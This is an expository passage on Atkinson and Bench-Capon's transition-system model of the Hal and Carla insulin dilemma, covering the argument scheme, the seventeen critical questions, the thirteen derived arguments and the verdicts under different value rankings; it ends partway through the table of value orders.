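The six arguments of 2002 came from Bench-Capon's own reading of the dispute, and adding or omitting one could change the verdict. When he and Atkinson returned to Hal in 2006, they first described the situation, setting out what Hal and Carla each have, what each can do, and what happens under each combination of their choices. They then looked for arguments, each of which had to refer to that description. Someone who objects that taking the insulin will kill Carla must be able to point to a course of events in the model in which Hal takes it and she dies.

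Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, concede that the generation of arguments and objections had been rather ad hoc. They wanted to tie both to a formal model so that a program could eventually produce them. They divide practical reasoning into three stages. In problem formulation, the reasoner decides which facts, actions and values are relevant and builds the model. In epistemic reasoning, the reasoner works out which state of the model he is in. Action selection covers the rest of the procedure, from constructing arguments to ranking values. The modeller still has to use a great deal of judgement, but mostly in the first stage, where other people can inspect it.

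### The transition system

The model is an action-based alternating transition system (AATS), a structure from Wooldridge and van der Hoek's *On obligations and normative ability* (2005). The paper studies norms as restrictions on what agents may do, which first requires a description of everything they are physically able to do, whether or not it is lawful or sensible. In the insulin model, taking Carla's insulin is therefore one of Hal's available actions before anyone asks whether he is justified in taking it.

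For n agents, an AATS is a tuple S = ⟨Q, q0, Ag, Ac_1, ..., Ac_n, ρ, τ, Φ, π⟩:

- Q is a finite, non-empty set of *states*, and q0 is the initial state.
- Ag = {1, ..., n} is the set of *agents*.
- Ac_i is the set of *actions* open to agent i. No action belongs to two agents, so Hal's doing nothing and Carla's doing nothing count as different actions.
- ρ is the *precondition function*. For each action α, ρ(α) is the set of states in which an agent can perform α.
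- τ is the *transition function*. If the agents perform the joint action j in state q, the resulting state is τ(q, j). The function is partial, which means that it gives no result where j is impossible.
- Φ is a set of basic propositions, such as "Carla is alive", and π(q) is the set of those that are true in state q.

A *joint action* contains one action from each agent, so the set of all joint actions is J_Ag = Ac_1 × ... × Ac_n. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in their later survey, "joint" means only that the agents act at the same time, not that they cooperate. One agent's choice therefore may not determine the next state, which can also depend on what the others do.

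This structure describes what can happen but not why anyone would care. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add a set of values Av_i for each agent and a *valuation function*:

δ : Q × Q × Av_Ag → {+, –, =}

Here δ(q, q′, v) is + if the move from q to q′ promotes the value v, – if it demotes v, and = if it does neither. The 2006 version of their paper had values written on the diagram but no such function. The function matters for automation because a program can work out the marks by comparing the two states. The function gives only the direction of a change, so a small loss and a large one both count as –.

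### Hal and Carla in three digits

The insulin model records, in order, whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Each fact is written as 1 if true and 0 if false, so 011 describes someone who has no insulin but has money and is alive.

Three digits allow eight combinations. The authors exclude 110 and 100 because a person with insulin will live. The remaining six are 111, 101, 011, 001, 010 and 000. Each of Hal's six states can occur with each of Carla's, so together they have 6 × 6 = 36 states.

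In 24 of these states Hal has no insulin. The story also requires that both people are alive and that Carla has insulin, which leaves the four possible starting states in the table. (The general definition uses q0 for whichever state comes first, but in the insulin model q0 is the name of one particular state.)

| Starting state | Who has money | Hal | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | neither | 001 | 101 |
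| q1 | only Carla | 001 | 111 |
| q2 | only Hal | 011 | 101 |
| q3 | both | 011 | 111 |

The story does not specify who has money. Hal knows whether he has any himself, but not whether Carla does.

Hal has three actions: he can take Carla's insulin, compensate her, or do nothing. Carla can buy insulin or do nothing. To compensate means that Hal buys insulin and gives it to Carla or, if she already has insulin, gives her money. Three actions for Hal and two for Carla would make six joint actions, but the model uses only four:

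- j0: both do nothing.
- j1: Hal takes the insulin, and Carla does nothing.
- j2: Hal does nothing, and Carla buys insulin.
- j3: Hal compensates Carla, and Carla does nothing.

The model has two kinds of value, life and freedom, with a separate value of each kind for Hal and Carla. Hal's life (L_H) is demoted when Hal dies, and Carla's life (L_C) when Carla dies. Freedom is the ability to act in a situation, and the model measures it by money. Hal's freedom (F_H) is demoted when he goes from having money to having none, and Carla's (F_C) when she does. In the 2002 analysis both people's lives came under one label, so an audience could not rank one above the other. With separate labels, an audience can rank either life higher or treat the two as equal.

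Property, which was the other value in 2002, is no longer on the list.

### Where each choice leads

The next table lists every transition from the four starting states and from the states that follow them. A dash means the joint action is unavailable. The marks show which values a transition promotes or demotes.

| State | Hal, Carla | j0: both do nothing | j1: Hal takes | j2: Carla buys | j3: Hal compensates |
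|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 001, 101 | q5 (L_H –) | q4 | – | – |
| q1 | 001, 111 | q7 (L_H –) | q6 | – | – |
| q2 | 011, 101 | q9 (L_H –) | q8 | – | – |
| q3 | 011, 111 | q11 (L_H –) | q10 | – | – |
| q4 | 101, 001 | q12 (L_C –) | – | – | – |
| q6 | 101, 011 | q13 (L_C –) | – | q14 (F_C –) | – |
| q8 | 111, 001 | q15 (L_C –) | – | – | q14 (F_H –) |
| q10 | 111, 011 | q18 (L_C –) | – | q17 (F_C –) | q16 (F_H –) |
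| q17 | 111, 101 | q17 | – | – | q16 (F_H –, F_C +) |

Hal is dead in q5, q7, q9 and q11, and Carla is dead in q12, q13, q15 and q18. Both are alive in q14, q16 and q17. Only 19 of the 36 states occur in the story.

Suppose the case starts in state q1, where only Carla has money. If Hal does nothing, he dies, and Carla keeps her insulin and her money (q7). If he takes the insulin, he survives, and Carla has money but no insulin (q6). If she then does nothing, she dies with her money unspent (q13). If she buys insulin, both live, and neither has any money (q14). Hal cannot compensate her on any of these paths.

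Now suppose that only Hal has money (q2). If he does nothing, he dies before he can spend it (q9). If he takes Carla's insulin, he has insulin and money, while she has neither (q8). She can do nothing for herself, so the next step depends on Hal. If he keeps his money, she dies (q15). If he replaces her insulin, both live, and neither has any money (q14).

Both stories can therefore end in q14, although Carla paid for her own replacement in one and Hal paid for it in the other. A state records what people have, not how they came to have it, so q14 does not show whether Hal still owes Carla anything.

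The column for j1 contains no marks. Hal is alive before and after he takes the insulin, and Carla has not yet lost her life or her money, so by the definition of δ taking it is neutral for all four values. The case for taking the insulin comes from the minus on the alternative, j0, under which Hal dies. The case against comes from a minus that appears one step later, when Carla dies or has to spend her money. Someone who checked only the immediate result of each action would miss the danger to Carla. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon later acknowledged that their original argument scheme considers only the next state, and they developed new schemes that take longer-term consequences into account.

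Because the model measures freedom by money, it also counts no loss of freedom when someone dies with money, as in q9 and q13, although a dead person cannot act. In *Modelling State Intervention*, Chorley and Bench-Capon correct this by requiring a person to be alive to have any freedom.

### An unwanted trip to the pharmacy

A more serious mistake concerns buying. The diagram of what a single person can do includes a general rule that anyone with money and no insulin can buy some. Hal has money and no insulin in q2 and q3. If he buys insulin in q2, he spends his money and leaves Carla's insulin alone. The result is q14, the same state he would reach by taking her insulin and replacing it. In q3, buying leads to q16, which he could also reach by taking her insulin and compensating her. The dilemma therefore disappears in both states where Hal has money.

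Hal has no time to buy insulin, so a human reader ignores that option, and his list of actions omits it. But the model still has to include buying, because Carla must be able to buy insulin later and Hal must be able to buy it for her. The simple model doesn't record that buying is impossible at first and possible afterwards.

The problem became pressing when the Liverpool group wrote a program to simulate the case, because a program given the general rule produces an argument that Hal should go and buy insulin. Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, describe the repaired model. It has three changes:

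- A new digit records whether the shops are open. They are shut when Hal loses his insulin and open by the next step.
- Health has three levels: 2 for good health, 1 for critical and 0 for dead.
- Money has three levels: 2 for more than enough to buy insulin, 1 for exactly enough and 0 for not enough.

The change to health corrects the timing. In the simple model, the code 001 describes both Hal at the start of q0, when he is about to die, and Carla after he has taken her insulin, when her need is not yet urgent, so either of them dies if nothing happens in the next step. In the repaired model, Hal starts at level 1 and Carla at level 2, which gives her one more step than he had. Taking the insulin also raises Hal's health from 1 to 2, which promotes his life, so the program finds a positive reason to take it, whereas the simple model had only a reason to avoid the alternative.

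In the repaired model, Hal compensates Carla by giving her one unit of money, with which she can buy insulin herself. The extra level of money lets the model record this payment even if Carla already has some money, which a single yes-or-no digit could not do.

Chorley and colleagues work through the case in which each person starts with one unit of money. Once Hal has taken the insulin, he is healthy and still has his money. Carla is healthy too, but has no insulin. The model now allows all the remaining combinations of their choices:

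| Hal | Carla | Result |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing | Carla becomes critical; each keeps one unit |
| does nothing | buys | Carla has insulin and no money; Hal keeps one unit |
| compensates | does nothing | Carla becomes critical, with two units; Hal has none |
| compensates | buys | Carla has insulin and one unit; Hal has none |

In the last row, Carla has what she had before Hal came. Because of the first row, she must buy insulin in the step after she becomes critical. If Hal pays her in that step but she does not buy, she dies with two units of money. If Carla had no money of her own, she could not buy insulin in the step in which Hal paid her, so under these rules he would have to pay while she was still healthy. The simple model could not represent late payment, because compensation in that model delivered the insulin directly.

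These repairs make the model much larger. Chorley and colleagues count sixteen possible states for each person, up from six, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 for the two of them. The count is not quite clear, since the only restriction they mention is that anyone with insulin is in good health, which would leave 24 states per person. Some of the 256 are also impossible, because the shops cannot be open for Hal and shut for Carla. Adding another yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and adding another person multiplies it by the number of states that person can be in, so three diabetics with sixteen states each would have 4,096. People can check a table of nine rows by hand, but they need a program to check a model of this size.

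Chorley and Bench-Capon then add the government as a third agent, with a variable for whether its reserves have gone up or down. They also add a variable called Owes, which becomes 1 when Hal takes the insulin and returns to 0 if he compensates Carla. The two histories that ended in q14 now end in different states, because Owes is still 1 if Carla bought her own replacement and 0 if Hal paid for it. A value of 1 means only that Hal has taken something and not paid. The name suggests that he ought to pay, which is the point that Coleman and his critics dispute, so a modeller who attaches a fine to Owes takes a position in that dispute.

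### Choices that the program cannot check

Choosing the values is also part of problem formulation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that some researchers have looked for a general list, for example in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, but that modellers often still choose values to suit the problem. Two people who agree on a list can still disagree about what promotes its values. One may think Carla loses freedom only when she has no money left, while the other thinks she loses some as soon as a stranger enters her house. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) extends the method so that a model can record such differences.

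The modeller also chooses how to represent insulin. With one digit, Hal can take either all of Carla's supply or none of it. Coleman's version, in which Carla keeps her daily dose, would need at least one more level of insulin, just as the simulation needed more levels of money.

The unwanted purchase was easy to notice because it led to an argument that contradicted the story. An omitted action produces no argument, so it is easier to miss. After Hal takes the insulin in q0, he has insulin and Carla has none, which is the starting position with the roles reversed. The paper's diagram for a single person allows anyone without insulin to take someone else's, but its list of Carla's actions contains only buying and doing nothing. If she could take the insulin back, q4 would lead to q0 again, and the two of them could keep taking it from each other indefinitely. There may be good reasons to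 exclude this, for example if Hal has already used what he took. But Christie thought that Carla could defend her insulin by force if she came home in time, and this model gives her no way to resist.

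## Producing arguments with a scheme and attacking them with critical questions

The transition table shows that Hal dies if he does nothing and that Carla may die later if he takes her insulin. Each entry becomes an argument only when someone states which action it favours and why. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this by filling in their argument scheme from the model, and they use the scheme's critical questions to find attacks on the resulting arguments.

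### From Walton's scheme to Atkinson's

Walton's basic scheme for practical reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. G is a goal for agent a.
2. Doing action A is sufficient for a to achieve G.
3. Therefore a ought to do A.

Walton attached four critical questions to the scheme. Are there other ways to achieve G? Is it possible to do A? Does agent a have other goals that matter? Does A have other consequences that matter? Walton also gave a version in which A is necessary for G, which Atkinson and colleagues treat as the special case where the answer to the first question is no.

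They keep Walton's approach but find his notion of a goal ambiguous. Their example is a man in Liverpool whose friend in London, 200 miles away, is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. The man must reach London before 4.30 pm to catch him, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15. He could explain taking that train by saying that he wants to be in London before 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires him to say goodbye in person. Any of these could be G in Walton's scheme, but each is open to different counter-proposals. If he only wants to be in London on time, he could drive. If he wants to see his friend, he could meet him at Heathrow and never go into London. If friendship is what matters, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

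Atkinson therefore separates the resulting state, the goal and the value:

- In circumstances R,
- do action A,
- to reach state S,
- which realises goal G,
- which promotes value V.

S is everything that is true after the action. G is the part of S that the agent wanted, and V is the reason for wanting it. In the train journey example, S includes the man's absence from Liverpool, G is seeing his friend, and V is friendship.

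People rarely fill in all five places when they argue. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, discuss the 2003 argument that "we should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". The speaker names an action and a result but gives no reason for wanting the result. An opponent who replies that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is guessing at the reason, and the speaker may have had another in mind. Leaving the reason out can help the speaker, since listeners may supply their own, but it makes the argument hard to criticise.

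The scheme also has a negative form: in circumstances R, do A to avoid state S, which would realise G and so demote V. "Goal" is an odd word here, because G now stands for the unwelcome features of S. Some researchers divide goals into those to pursue and those to avoid. Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead mark the value as promoted or demoted, because the same outcome can be good for one value and bad for another. For example, if Carla spends her last money on insulin, she protects her life but loses her freedom.

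Hal's case depends on the negative form of the scheme. The transition table contains only one plus, for Carla's freedom when Hal pays her after she has already bought insulin, and every other mark is a minus. The 2006 version of the paper stated only the positive form, although five of its eight arguments for actions were already based on avoiding a loss.

### Seventeen ways to object

Atkinson divided the goal into S, G and V. This turned Walton's question about other ways to achieve the goal into three questions, and split his question about other goals and his question about consequences into two each. She also added questions about premises that Walton had taken for granted, bringing the total to sixteen. Introducing joint actions added a seventeenth, because the result of an action could then depend on somebody else.

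| What is in dispute | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | CQ1: Are the circumstances as described? |
| The effects | CQ2: Does the action lead to S? CQ3: Does S include G? CQ4: Does G promote V? |
| Alternatives | Could another action lead to the same state (CQ5), realise the same goal (CQ6) or promote the same value (CQ7)? |
| Side effects and lost opportunities | Does the action also demote V (CQ8), demote another value (CQ9) or promote another value (CQ10)? CQ11: Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |
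| Possibility | Are the circumstances (CQ12), the action (CQ13), the resulting state (CQ14) and the goal (CQ15) possible? |
| The value | CQ16: Is V a legitimate value? |
| Other agents | CQ17: Will the others do their part? |

*Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, by Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes a program that puts nine of these questions to someone defending a policy. In their example, the British government wants to reduce road deaths and can either install speed cameras or educate motorists. The values are life, compliance with the law, the government's budget and freedom. The program treats some objections as fatal and others as warnings, which the defender may accept and still continue.

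A dispute about the facts (CQ1) starts when someone denies R, and they may also say what they believe instead. Atkinson and colleagues give a medical example with software agents called Jay, Kay and El. Kay proposes leaving a patient untreated because that is cheap, and assumes that the patient's platelets are not very sticky and so are unlikely to form clots. Jay replies that the platelets are very sticky. The parties can settle such a dispute by investigating or by asking someone whose word they both accept.

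Objections to the effects (CQ2 to CQ4) challenge the link between the action and the benefit. An opponent of speed cameras might say that the fines are too small to deter anyone, or that speeding isn't what causes the deaths. Atkinson and colleagues list seven versions of the CQ2 attack, from a bare denial to the claim that the action leads to a different state that demotes another value. A defender can answer with evidence, or concede the point and show that the action still promotes the value in another way. Wyner and colleagues' program allows the second reply, and a mistake about the resulting state defeats the argument only if the action no longer promotes the value.

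Evidence helps less with CQ4, because two people can agree on everything that will happen when Hal enters Carla's house and still disagree about whether it reduces her freedom. Atkinson and colleagues class this as a dispute about what is true, but it is at least partly about what the word "freedom" covers.

Someone who raises an alternative (CQ5 to CQ7) grants that the action would work but proposes another. If the government wants education to save lives, a critic can say that cameras might save lives too. The defender can reply that the alternative is unavailable or that it is worse in some other way, as cameras are for privacy. The argument that Hal should buy insulin, which the simple model wrongly allowed, is an attack of this kind, and the right reply is that he has no time.

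Attacks based on side effects vary greatly in strength. If the action demotes the value it is supposed to promote (CQ8), it is self-defeating, and in the program of Wyner and colleagues this defeats the argument. If it demotes a different value (CQ9), the program issues only a warning, for example that cameras will reduce freedom, which raises the question of whether compliance with the law is still worth pursuing. The defender may deny that cameras will reduce freedom, propose another action that would restore it, deny that this kind of freedom is worth promoting, or admit the loss and rank compliance higher.

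CQ10 is hardly an objection, since the person who raises it agrees with the action and gives a different reason for it. The reason matters if people later treat the action as a precedent. Someone who raises CQ11 objects that the action misses an opportunity. For instance, a government that installs cameras for the revenue from fines gives up the opportunity to save lives by educating motorists. A defender has to show that the two actions are compatible or that the lost benefit matters less.

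*Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* objects to describing these exchanges as challenges to a presumption. Practical reasoning concerns a proposal rather than a proposition, so there are normally several good reasons on both sides at once, and it is misleading to say that a burden of proof passes back and forth. This is a fair criticism of the idea that a reason stands only until someone challenges it successfully. Cameras that reduce privacy may still save lives, and a defender who cannot answer CQ9 still has that reason for wanting them. The criticism weakens the Liverpool method as a whole less. An attack based on CQ9 fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value higher than the attacking argument's, and this ranking leaves room for the subjective judgement that, according to the article, any appraisal of such arguments must contain.

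Questions about possibility (CQ12 to CQ15) are broader than CQ1. An opponent who raises CQ12 claims that the circumstances could never occur, not just that they don't hold now. In the insulin model, CQ12 would defeat an argument that begins with Hal having insulin and being dead, because the modellers excluded such states. Atkinson and colleagues trace most disputes about possibility to differences of language or representation, except for whether the action itself is possible, which they treat as a factual matter. They recommend that people settle these disputes and the facts before arguing about what is best.

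A critic who attacks the value itself (CQ16) denies that V should count at all. If someone urged Hal to take the insulin because Carla deserved to suffer, the natural reply would be that her suffering is not a good, whatever the facts are. But the same question can exclude respectable reasons. The insulin model lists life and freedom as values but not property, so a critic who wanted to object that Hal would be infringing Carla's property rights would have to get property added to the list before the argument began.

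CQ17 concerns plans that need other people's cooperation. If the government installs cameras and motorists ignore them, it collects fines and intrudes on people's privacy but saves no lives. Atkinson had earlier treated this as a form of CQ2, since the action leads to a different state from the one promised. She and Bench-Capon separated the two because they call for different answers. To answer CQ17, the government has to explain why slowing down is in motorists' interest, because evidence about cause and effect won't show that they will do it.

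### Conditions that a program can test

In their 2007 paper on transition systems, Atkinson and Bench-Capon restate the positive scheme and all seventeen questions as conditions on the AATS. Suppose someone argues that in state q_x agent i should do α_i, as its part of the joint action j_n. The model supports the argument if:

- τ(q_x, j_n) = q_y, so the joint action leads to q_y;
- p ∈ π(q_y) and p ∉ π(q_x), so a proposition p, the goal, becomes true;
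- δ(q_x, q_y, v) = +, so the move promotes the value v.

Each attack is a further condition on the same functions. Four of these attacks follow, where q* is the state the agents are actually in.

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| CQ1, the facts | q* ≠ q_x and q* ∉ ρ(α_i) |
| CQ7, another way to promote the value | for some j_m ≠ j_n, τ(q_x, j_m) = q_z and δ(q_x, q_z, v) = + |
| CQ9, harm to another value | δ(q_x, q_y, w) = – for some w ≠ v |
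| CQ17, the other agents | some j_m ≠ j_n contains the same α_i, but τ(q_x, j_m) ≠ τ(q_x, j_n) |

State q10, in which Hal has taken the insulin and both people have money, illustrates two of these critical questions. If Hal now does nothing, Carla lives if she buys insulin (j2, leading to q17) and dies if she does not (j0, leading to q18). Hal's action is the same in both cases, so the condition for CQ17 holds, and anyone who advises him to leave Carla to buy insulin has to explain why she will. If he compensates her instead (j3, leading to q16), the transition has a minus for his freedom, so the condition for CQ9 holds.

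The formal version of CQ1 is narrower than the verbal one because it applies only if the agent is wrong about the state and the action is impossible in the real state. Suppose a friend tells Hal not to take the insulin because Carla has no money to replace it, when she has plenty. Hal can leave the insulin alone whether she is rich or poor, so the second condition fails and a program using this version would generate no objection, even though the mistake invalidates the friend's reason. Wyner and colleagues noticed the ambiguity, and their program checks separately whether the action is possible in the real state and whether it would still promote the value there.

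Eight of the questions (CQ2 to CQ4 and CQ12 to CQ16) cannot arise between people who share one model, because any argument built from a model is consistent with it. If Hal and Carla accept the same transition table, they cannot dispute what each action leads to, but they can still disagree about which state they are in, what the other will do, and which action is best. To illustrate the eight questions, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to invent two agents with different models, one of whom recognised a proposition that the other ignored. They also found that CQ3 reduces to CQ2, since a goal in the AATS is one of the propositions that make up the state.

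### Thirteen arguments about Hal and Carla

Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the transition table to derive eight arguments for or against actions, and add five factual ones. Most of the dispute is in A1, A2, A3, A5 and A11.

A1 is Hal's basic reason for taking the insulin. In all four starting states, doing nothing (j0) demotes L_H, while taking the insulin (j1), his only alternative, neither promotes nor demotes it. The positive scheme therefore produces no argument, but the negative scheme produces A1: where Hal has no insulin, he should take Carla's to avoid his death, which would demote L_H.

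A2 starts from q0, where neither person has money. If Hal takes the insulin, they reach q4, where Carla has neither insulin nor the means to buy it. The only joint action left is j0, which leads to q12, where she is dead. So when Carla has no money, Hal should not take the insulin, because her death would demote L_C. A2 attacks A1 by pointing to a side effect (CQ9). But L_C is demoted on the second step, and the exact condition for CQ9 covers only the first, so a program that applied it literally would miss A2.

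A11 is a milder objection to A1 and starts from q1, where only Carla has money. After Hal takes the insulin (q6), she can either buy more and end up with no money (q14), or keep her money and die (q13). Presumably she will buy more. So when Hal has no money and Carla has some, he should not take the insulin, because doing so would leave her with no money and demote F_C. A critic could use CQ17 to question whether Carla would buy more, but this would not help Hal, because if she didn't, she would die as a result of his taking the insulin.

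A3 answers A2 because Hal can protect Carla's life without giving up his own. In q2, where only Hal has money, both of them live if he takes the insulin (q8) and then compensates Carla (q14). Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version of A3 is that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla so that she is alive and has money, which promotes L_C and F_C. But in q2 she has no money at the start or the end. She ends with money only in q3, where both people start with some and compensation leads to q16, so A3 protects her life in q2 and her money in q3.

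A5 is another reply to A2. In q3 Hal takes the insulin (q10), and Carla buys a replacement with her own money (q17). Both live and Hal keeps his money, so the argument has the values L_C and F_H. A3 and A5 attack each other because they assign the cost to different people.

Neither A3 nor A5 strictly satisfies the formal version of the positive scheme. Carla is alive at the beginning and the end, so δ marks her life with = rather than +. "Promotes" here has to mean "protects from a loss that would otherwise follow", and a modeller could express the same point with the negative scheme. Both arguments also recommend two successive actions, but the scheme covers only one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later addressed this limitation in *Taking the Long View*. Finally, each argument has two values, although a VAF assigns exactly one to every argument.

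The table lists all thirteen arguments. The states column gives the starting states in which each argument holds in the model, which are sometimes fewer than its wording suggests. The last two columns compare the targets in the published list with those used in the paper's evaluation of the arguments.

| | Action or claim | Value | States | Targets as listed | Targets in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
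| A1 | Hal takes the insulin, to avoid his death | L_H | q0, q1, q2, q3 | none | none |
| A2 | Hal does not take it, to avoid Carla's death | L_C | q0, q2 | A1 | A1 |
| A3 | Hal takes it and compensates Carla | L_C, F_C | q2, q3 | A2, A5 | A2, A5 |
| A4 | Carla has money | truth | q1, q3 | A2 | A2, A6 |
| A5 | Hal takes it and Carla buys more; Hal keeps his money | L_C, F_H | q3 | A2, A3 | A2, A3 |
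| A6 | Carla has no money | truth | q0, q2 | A5 | A4, A5, A13 |
| A7 | Carla does not buy, to keep her money | F_C | q1, q3 | A5 | A5 |
| A8 | Hal cannot compensate | truth | q0, q1 | A3 | A3 |
| A9 | Hal has money | truth | q2, q3 | A8, A11 | A8, A10, A13 |
| A10 | Hal has no money | truth | q0, q1 | A9 | A9 |
| A11 | Hal does not take it, to avoid Carla's losing her money | F_C | q1 | A1 | A1 |
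| A12 | Hal takes it and does not compensate, to keep his money | F_H | q2, q3 | A5 | A3 |
| A13 | Hal takes it and Carla buys more, so that she lives | L_C | q1 | A2 | A2 |

A13 is the counterpart of A5 for the case where Hal has no money to keep. A7 looks perverse, because Carla will die if she refuses to buy insulin and Hal doesn't compensate her. But the money she would spend on insulin is a real cost, and an audience that ranks her life above her money can dismiss A7.

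### Errors in the published list

The values on the paper's diagram match those in the list, but some of the listed attacks are wrong. The 2008 text's later reasoning requires A12 to attack A3, although the text lists it as attacking A5. The content of the arguments also points to A3. A12 is an argument for Hal to take the insulin and keep his money, which is what he does under A5, whereas under A3 he would pay.

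The evaluation confirms this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon claim that no audience that ranks Hal's freedom at least as high as Carla's life accepts A3. For that to hold in every state, an unattacked argument with the value F_H must attack A3, and A12 is the only candidate. They made the same mistake in 2006, when they printed the same list and followed it with the same reasoning. The 2008 version adds a sentence saying that an attack from A2 excludes A3, where A2 is probably a misprint for A12.

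A9, the claim that Hal has money, has a similar problem. In the list it attacks A11, but in the evaluation it attacks A13 and nothing attacks A11. Here both attacks make sense, because A11 and A13 each assume that Hal has no money. If A9 defeats A11 whenever Hal has money, A1 has one fewer attacker in q2 and q3.

One attack is missing from both versions. A5 depends on Hal having money, and A10 is the claim that he has none, but A10 attacks only A9. Two specialists made these small slips in a list of thirteen arguments that they wrote by hand and published twice, which is a good reason to want a program that derives the attacks from the model.

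### Facts and the value "truth"

Five of the arguments (A4, A6, A8, A9 and A10) are claims about who has money or what Hal can do, not recommendations for action. A VAF needs a value for every argument, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon label these five "truth" and have every audience rank truth highest, as Bench-Capon did in 2003. They describe the label as a convenient device.

A2 is the argument that Hal should leave the insulin alone because Carla is too poor to replace it, and A4 is the objection that she has money. If A4 had an ordinary value instead of a high-ranked one, an audience that cared most about Carla's life could rank L_C above that value and keep A2. The audience would then be treating Carla as poor because it values her life so much, which makes no sense.

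Ranking truth highest does not settle the conflict between A4 and A6 or the one between A9 and A10, because both sides have the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon resolve these conflicts by considering one starting state at a time. In q1, for instance, Carla has money and Hal has none, so they let A4 defeat A6 and A10 defeat A9. Hal himself knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does. The diagram marks this difference by labelling the claims about his money T_H and those about hers T_C. To decide what to do, he has to work through the arguments once assuming that Carla can afford insulin and again assuming that she can't. The framework cannot represent his belief that she very probably can.

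The label marks only the kind of claim, not whether it is true, so a false statement of fact defeats whatever it attacks unless somebody contradicts it. Assumptions inside other arguments need checking for the same reason. In the medical example, Jay recommends aspirin to prevent clotting. Kay objects that the patient has a history of gastritis and that aspirin would cause dangerous acidity. This objection assumes that no proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, is available. Both arguments concern the patient's safety, so Kay's defeats Jay's for every audience. El knows that the drug is available, but until El says so, no accepted argument supports aspirin.

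## Reaching a verdict on taking and on paying

Whether Hal should take the insulin depends on which audiences accept A1, the argument that he should take it to stay alive. Whether he should pay depends on which audiences accept A3, the argument that he should take it and compensate Carla. Atkinson and Bench-Capon work out the preferred extension for each starting state and check whether it contains A1 and A3. The calculations here use the attacks from their evaluation because their published list of attacks contains errors.

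They assume that every audience ranks each person's life above that person's freedom (L_H > F_H and L_C > F_C), since a dead person cannot exercise freedom. An audience may still rank one person's freedom above another's life, for example by caring more about Hal's money than Carla's survival.

### Accepted reasons that do not guide action

Nothing attacks A7, A11 or A12, so every audience accepts all three. A11 is a reason for Hal to leave the insulin alone, so that Carla can keep her money. A12 is a reason for him to take the insulin and keep his own money. He cannot act on both, so an audience needs a way to choose an action based on the arguments it accepts.

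Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that a person should act on *effective* arguments, those that "do not feature in an unsuccessful attack". They must mean only that the argument making the failed attack is ineffective, although the wording also covers its target. They count A1 as effective whenever an audience accepts it, on the ground that A1 attacks nothing.

Suppose that neither person has money (q0) and that the audience prefers Hal's life to Carla's. A2, the argument that Hal should leave the insulin because Carla will die without it, attacks A1 but fails, so the audience accepts A1 and Hal should take the insulin. The audience also accepts A2, because nobody has rebutted it, but A2 is ineffective. By keeping A2 on the list, the audience acknowledges that Carla will die if Hal saves himself and that he can answer A2 only by preferring his own life.

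### The verdict in each starting state

Once it is settled who has money, the true factual arguments defeat the false ones, along with every practical argument that relies on a false one. The table shows which arguments remain and which rankings then lead to A1 and A3.

| State | Factual arguments that stand | Practical arguments not ruled out by the facts | Audience accepts A1 (take) if | Audience accepts A3 (take and pay) if |
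|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, neither has money | A6, A8, A10 | A1, A2, A7, A11, A12 | L_H > L_C | never |
| q1, only Carla has money | A4, A8, A10 | A1, A5, A7, A11, A12, A13 | L_H > F_C | never |
| q2, only Hal has money | A6, A9 | A1, A2, A3, A7, A11, A12 | L_H > F_C | L_C > F_H |
| q3, both have money | A4, A9 | A1, A3, A5, A7, A11, A12 | L_H > F_C | F_C > F_H |

In q0, Hal has no money (A10), so he cannot compensate Carla (A8), which defeats A3. Carla has no money either (A6), which defeats A5 and A13, the two arguments that rely on her buying more. This leaves A2 unanswered. An audience accepts A1 only if it prefers Hal's life to Carla's, because A2's attack succeeds if the two lives rank equally.

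In q1, Carla has money (A4), which defeats A2. She can buy more insulin and live, as A13 describes, so the only remaining objection to A1 is A11, the cost to her. An audience accepts A1 unless it ranks her money at least as high as Hal's life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon print two lists of accepted arguments for this state, and only one includes A5. A5 requires Hal to have money, so the list without it makes more sense, but the choice does not affect A1.

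In q2, Carla cannot buy insulin, so only Hal's payment can save her. A12, his interest in keeping his money, attacks A3, the argument for paying. If the audience ranks Carla's life above Hal's freedom, this attack fails and A3 defeats A2. If the audience ranks his freedom higher, it rejects A3, and nothing defeats A2. But A2 does not then defeat the argument for taking the insulin, because this audience ranks Hal's life above his freedom, and therefore above Carla's life. It concludes that he should take the insulin, keep his money and let her die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's list for q2 omits the undefeated A2 even for this audience.

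In q3, A3 and A5 attack each other, and each has two values. The arguments share one value, Carla's life, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon in effect cancel. They then compare the remaining values, Carla's freedom (F_C) for A3 and Hal's freedom (F_H) for A5. If the audience ranks these equally, both attacks succeed and there are two preferred extensions, one with A3 and one with A5.

The condition L_H > F_C in q2 and q3 comes from A11. If A9 defeats A11, as in the published list, every audience accepts A1 in both states.

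### Five ways of ranking Hal and Carla

Atkinson and Bench-Capon define five value orders, which differ in how much weight a person gives himself and the other. The table lists each order from Hal's point of view, with the verdicts that follow from the conditions above.

| Order | Ranking for Hal | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | (L_H = L_C) > (F_H = F_C) | do not take | take | take and pay | take; paying is optional |
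| Self-interested | L_H > L_C > F_H > F_C | take | take | take and pay | take, do not pay |
| Selfish | L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C | take | take | take, do not pay | take, do not pay |
| Noble | L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H | do not take | take | take and pay | take and pay |
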